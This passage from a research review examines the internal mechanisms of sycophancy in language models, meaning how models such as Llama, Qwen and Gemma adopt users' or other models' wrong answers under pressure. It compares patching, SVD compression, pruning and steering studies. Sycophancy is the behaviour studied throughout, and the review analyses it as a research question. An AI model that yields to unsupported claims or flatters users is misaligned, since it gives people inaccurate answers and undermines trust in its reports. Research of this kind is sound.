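Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that pressure suppresses the model's normal reasoning rather than activating a sycophancy circuit. They used a sparse autoencoder at layer 19 to find features that had risen or fallen under pressure. Resetting the fallen features to their normal values lowered the probability of the suggested answer by 15.6 percentage points, while resetting the risen ones lowered it by 2.3 points.

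This is weak evidence against an active circuit. The model's answer is largely settled by layer 19, so the drop in these features may be a result of that answer. Resetting them raised the probability of the correct answer by only 1.8 points, and most of the freed probability went to the other wrong options. Attention heads in earlier layers that actively carried the claim could produce the same effects at layer 19.

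### The same heads before post-training

Kumarappan and Mujoo also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen on questions that both versions answered correctly with a probability above 80%. The base model yielded at least as often as the instruction-tuned one in 10 of 12 comparisons. The largest contrast they highlight is in Qwen2.5, where the base model yielded 92.0% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 37.9% when the other models' arguments appeared as the assistant's own earlier messages. They conclude that the vulnerability comes from pretraining.

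The comparison shows that models can yield heavily without post-training, but it is weaker evidence on whether post-training changed the mechanism. Post-training usually widens the leading answer's margin, so the same push would flip fewer answers afterwards. The researchers also inferred yielding from whether activations at layer 25 were closer to the average for the wrong answer than to the average for the correct one. In a version of this measure without the usual prompt ending, calculating the averages from more questions raised apparent yielding from 8% to 39%, even when all the other models argued for the correct answer.

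In the logit lens, the wrong answer also overtook the correct one at a similar layer in base and tuned models. However, the patching results come from the tuned models, and two networks can compute an answer at the same depth using different components.

Chen and colleagues causally compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B by patching individual heads in each. They used the same questions and a bare assertion ("The answer is (B).") instead of a user's opinion.

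| | Early heads, which carry the claim | Late heads, which retrieve the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten heads in common | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average effect in base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect in Instruct model | 0.116 | 0.118 |

The averages cover the ten strongest heads in the Instruct model. An effect of 0.116 means that restoring one head recovers 11.6% of what the claim took away. Post-training seems to have left answer retrieval unchanged and strengthened heads that already carried claims.

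The doubling is probably an overestimate. Heads that rank highest in one model tend to look weaker in any other, and across all the early heads, the effects were only about a third larger in the Instruct model. Each effect is measured as a share of its model's total, so the increase could also mean that the claim's influence became more concentrated in these heads while its total influence stayed the same. The Instruct model's prompts also used a chat template, which the base model's did not.

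None of the three accounts fully describes this result. The heads carry the user's claim and have no obvious role in confidence, which fits a separate pathway, but preference training didn't add that pathway. Training changed the strength of an existing signal, as in rerouting, but that signal was the user's claim, not the model's confidence. The comparison also includes SFT. It leaves out bare challenges, which use different heads, so a new mechanism for those remains possible.

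### One matrix in one MLP layer

Noël, in *Belief Without Justification* (2026), locates yielding in the weights of a single MLP layer. The method relies on the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix $W$ into a sum of simple operations:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each operation measures how much of the input lies along the direction $v_i$, multiplies that amount by the singular value $s_i$, and writes the result along the direction $u_i$. Suppose the two largest singular values are 10 and 3, and an input has 1 unit along $v_1$ and 2 units along $v_2$. The matrix writes 10 units along $u_1$ and 6 along $u_2$. Halving the largest singular value reduces the output along $u_1$ to 5 units and leaves the output along $u_2$ at 6.

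In eleven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, Noël compressed the part of one matrix that has the largest singular values. This cut sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points in ten of the models. Amplifying the same part raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts.

The exception was Mistral-7B-v0.3, where compliance was spread across many singular values and the method failed. Noël had predicted this failure from the weights, which is better evidence than an explanation found afterwards, although it concerns only one model. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* (2026), Noël also uses the singular values to choose which layer to edit before running any behavioural tests.

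Noël describes the result as a conflict between truthfulness and compliance that instruction tuning imposes on the same weights, rather than as the discovery of a removable compliance pathway. The side effects support the idea of shared weights. Strong compression also damaged other abilities, as we would expect if the dominant part of the matrix were used for many tasks. But mild compression could be harmless, and in Gemma-4-E2B it both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

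The conflict may predate instruction tuning. The dominant part of a matrix may date from pretraining, especially if post-training changes weights as little as DPO did in GPT-2 medium. A good test would apply the decomposition to the change in weights, $W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$. Sun and Troitskii did this in *Shortcuts in the Tail* for models fine-tuned to classify text. Removing the parts of the change with the smallest singular values made the models rely less on misleading shortcuts and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. If undoing part of the change in Noël's matrix stopped the yielding, that would suggest that tuning contributed to it. If applying the same compression to the base model also made it yield less, the matrix's role would predate tuning.

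### Why attention and MLP experiments disagree

Noël's result seems to contradict the finding that MLPs contribute almost nothing. Other work is divided too. Genadi and colleagues reduced yielding more by steering attention heads than by steering MLP layers. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) had already traced yielding in Llama-2 to particular heads, some of which also gathered unrelated information from the user's message. By contrast, *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reduced sycophancy in Gemma-2 by retraining about 3% of its MLP neurons. Changing those neurons is therefore enough to change the behaviour, but the behaviour may not have started there.

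The kind of pressure probably doesn't explain the conflict. Kumarappan and Mujoo mostly used arguments from several models, but they found the same layers when the pressure came from a single user. Chen and colleagues used a simple opinion and found attention heads at a similar depth.

A better explanation is that the experiments measure different things. Patching replaces only what differs between the runs with and without the claim, whereas compressing a matrix changes what it does on every input. In the hypothetical network below, the correct answer's lead is the sum of three contributions.

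| | No claim | Claim | Claim, attention patched | Claim, MLP patched | Claim, MLP silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0 | −6 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| MLP | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Everything else | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Final lead | 4 | −2 | 4 | −2 | 1 |

The user's claim acts only through attention, so patching the MLP has no effect. Silencing the MLP still prevents the flip, because the MLP always reduces the correct answer's lead and removing it makes that lead larger. An MLP matrix could therefore control how often a model yields even if the matrix doesn't respond to the user.

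The token position and layer of the measurements may also matter. Kumarappan and Mujoo patched MLPs only at the last token in layers 14 to 18, so they might have missed an MLP that processes the claim at the user's own words, before attention moves it, or one that acts in a later layer. The Mistral results are consistent with both studies, since attention carried the effect and no single MLP matrix controlled it. A researcher could settle the question in another model by compressing Noël's matrix and measuring both the lead without a claim and the push. If only the lead changed, the matrix would be affecting the model's resistance rather than how it handles the claim.

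### Does yielding reuse the machinery for learning from context?

Models need to be able to use information in a prompt, such as a correction from a textbook. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that yielding is an excessive use of this ability.

The first experiments tested four closed models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. The same wrong answer influenced the models much more when it was attributed to a credible source than when it came from the user. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source. But an unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

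In one version of the prompt, the researchers told the models that the user would see the answer, and in another that only a private grader would. Both versions said that only factual correctness would count. Changing who would see the answer made little difference, which counts against the idea that models yield to win approval in the moment. It doesn't rule out that models learned to yield because it won approval during preference training, since a habit learned that way might persist no matter who sees the answer.

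Models that adopted users' answers less often also adopted credible sources' answers less often. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. On half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the user's or source's answer was right, so some of the resistance left errors uncorrected.

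To test for shared machinery, Shapira and colleagues removed weights from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. They estimated how much each weight $w$ supported yielding from

$$\text{score}(w) = -\,w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on responses in which the model yielded. A high score means that setting the weight to zero should make those responses less probable. The researchers first excluded weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then removed the 1,000 with the highest scores, about one in ten million. They had used no examples of learning from external sources to choose them.

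The models yielded less, even on new questions and under new kinds of pressure. They also updated less from experts, reference works and tools, even when the source was right and the model was wrong. Their general abilities hardly changed. They could still infer the meaning of arbitrary labels from a few examples, so the damage was specific to claims about answers rather than to all learning from context.

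Larger leads alone can't explain this result, because the claims also moved the log-odds less. Comparing the size of that shift with the spread of each model's leads would show whether the shift was smaller only because all the logits had shrunk.

When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of updating from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85%, so a third is a substantial share of the highest overlap one could expect. Some of the remaining weights may respond specifically to users.

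This is good evidence against a pathway devoted entirely to pleasing the user. A base model also has to use context to predict text, so much of the mechanism probably comes from pretraining. But Shapira and colleagues did not compare training stages, and preference training could still have changed how much weight the model gives an unsupported claim.

### Separate directions can come from shared signals

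Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared sycophantic agreement, where a model repeats a user's false claim, with genuine agreement, where it repeats a true one. They used only questions whose answers the model clearly knew, and computed a direction for each behaviour from the model's activations just after its response.

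In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25. Steering along either direction changed the corresponding kind of agreement and hardly affected the other. Praise for the user had a separate direction throughout. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents and controls these behaviours separately.

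Separate directions don't require separate machinery, though. Suppose the network has one signal of strength $a$ for agreeing with the user and another, at right angles to it, of strength $t$ for the truth of the response. Genuine agreement then points along the sum of the two signals and sycophantic agreement along their difference. If the comparison includes true and false disagreements in equal numbers, the cosine between the two directions is

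$$\cos = \frac{a^2 - t^2}{a^2 + t^2}$$

A truth signal 7% as strong as the agreement signal gives a cosine of 0.99, and one 93% as strong gives 0.07. The measured change in cosine could therefore come from a truth signal that grows with depth, while the agreement signal is the same for both behaviours. This would also explain why steering is selective. Steering towards sycophantic agreement would push the model both to agree and to be wrong, and these pushes add up when the user is wrong but roughly cancel when the user is right.

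The study is also consistent with the evidence that making a model yield less harms useful updating. In the study, genuine agreement means confirming an answer the model already knew, so the model has nothing to learn from the user. An intervention could preserve that kind of agreement and still make the model ignore a correction it needed.

Different kinds of sycophancy can also share components. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) used system prompts to make Gemma-2 agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, across 948 social situations. A classifier given only the responses identified the motive with 57.8% accuracy, while probes on the activations identified it perfectly from layer 14 onwards. The probes may have partly detected the differences between the system prompts, but they were still 96.7% accurate without those prompts, when only the situation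 suggested a motive.

The abstract describes "distinct attention circuitry", but in the detailed results the three kinds of agreement used largely the same attention heads, and only agreement out of warmth had specialised heads of its own. Adding the direction for warmth or for approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced most of the corresponding change in behaviour, but removing any of the three directions from a run that already showed the behaviour had less than 7% of the largest possible effect. The directions identify each kind of agreement well, but the model can produce it almost as well without them.
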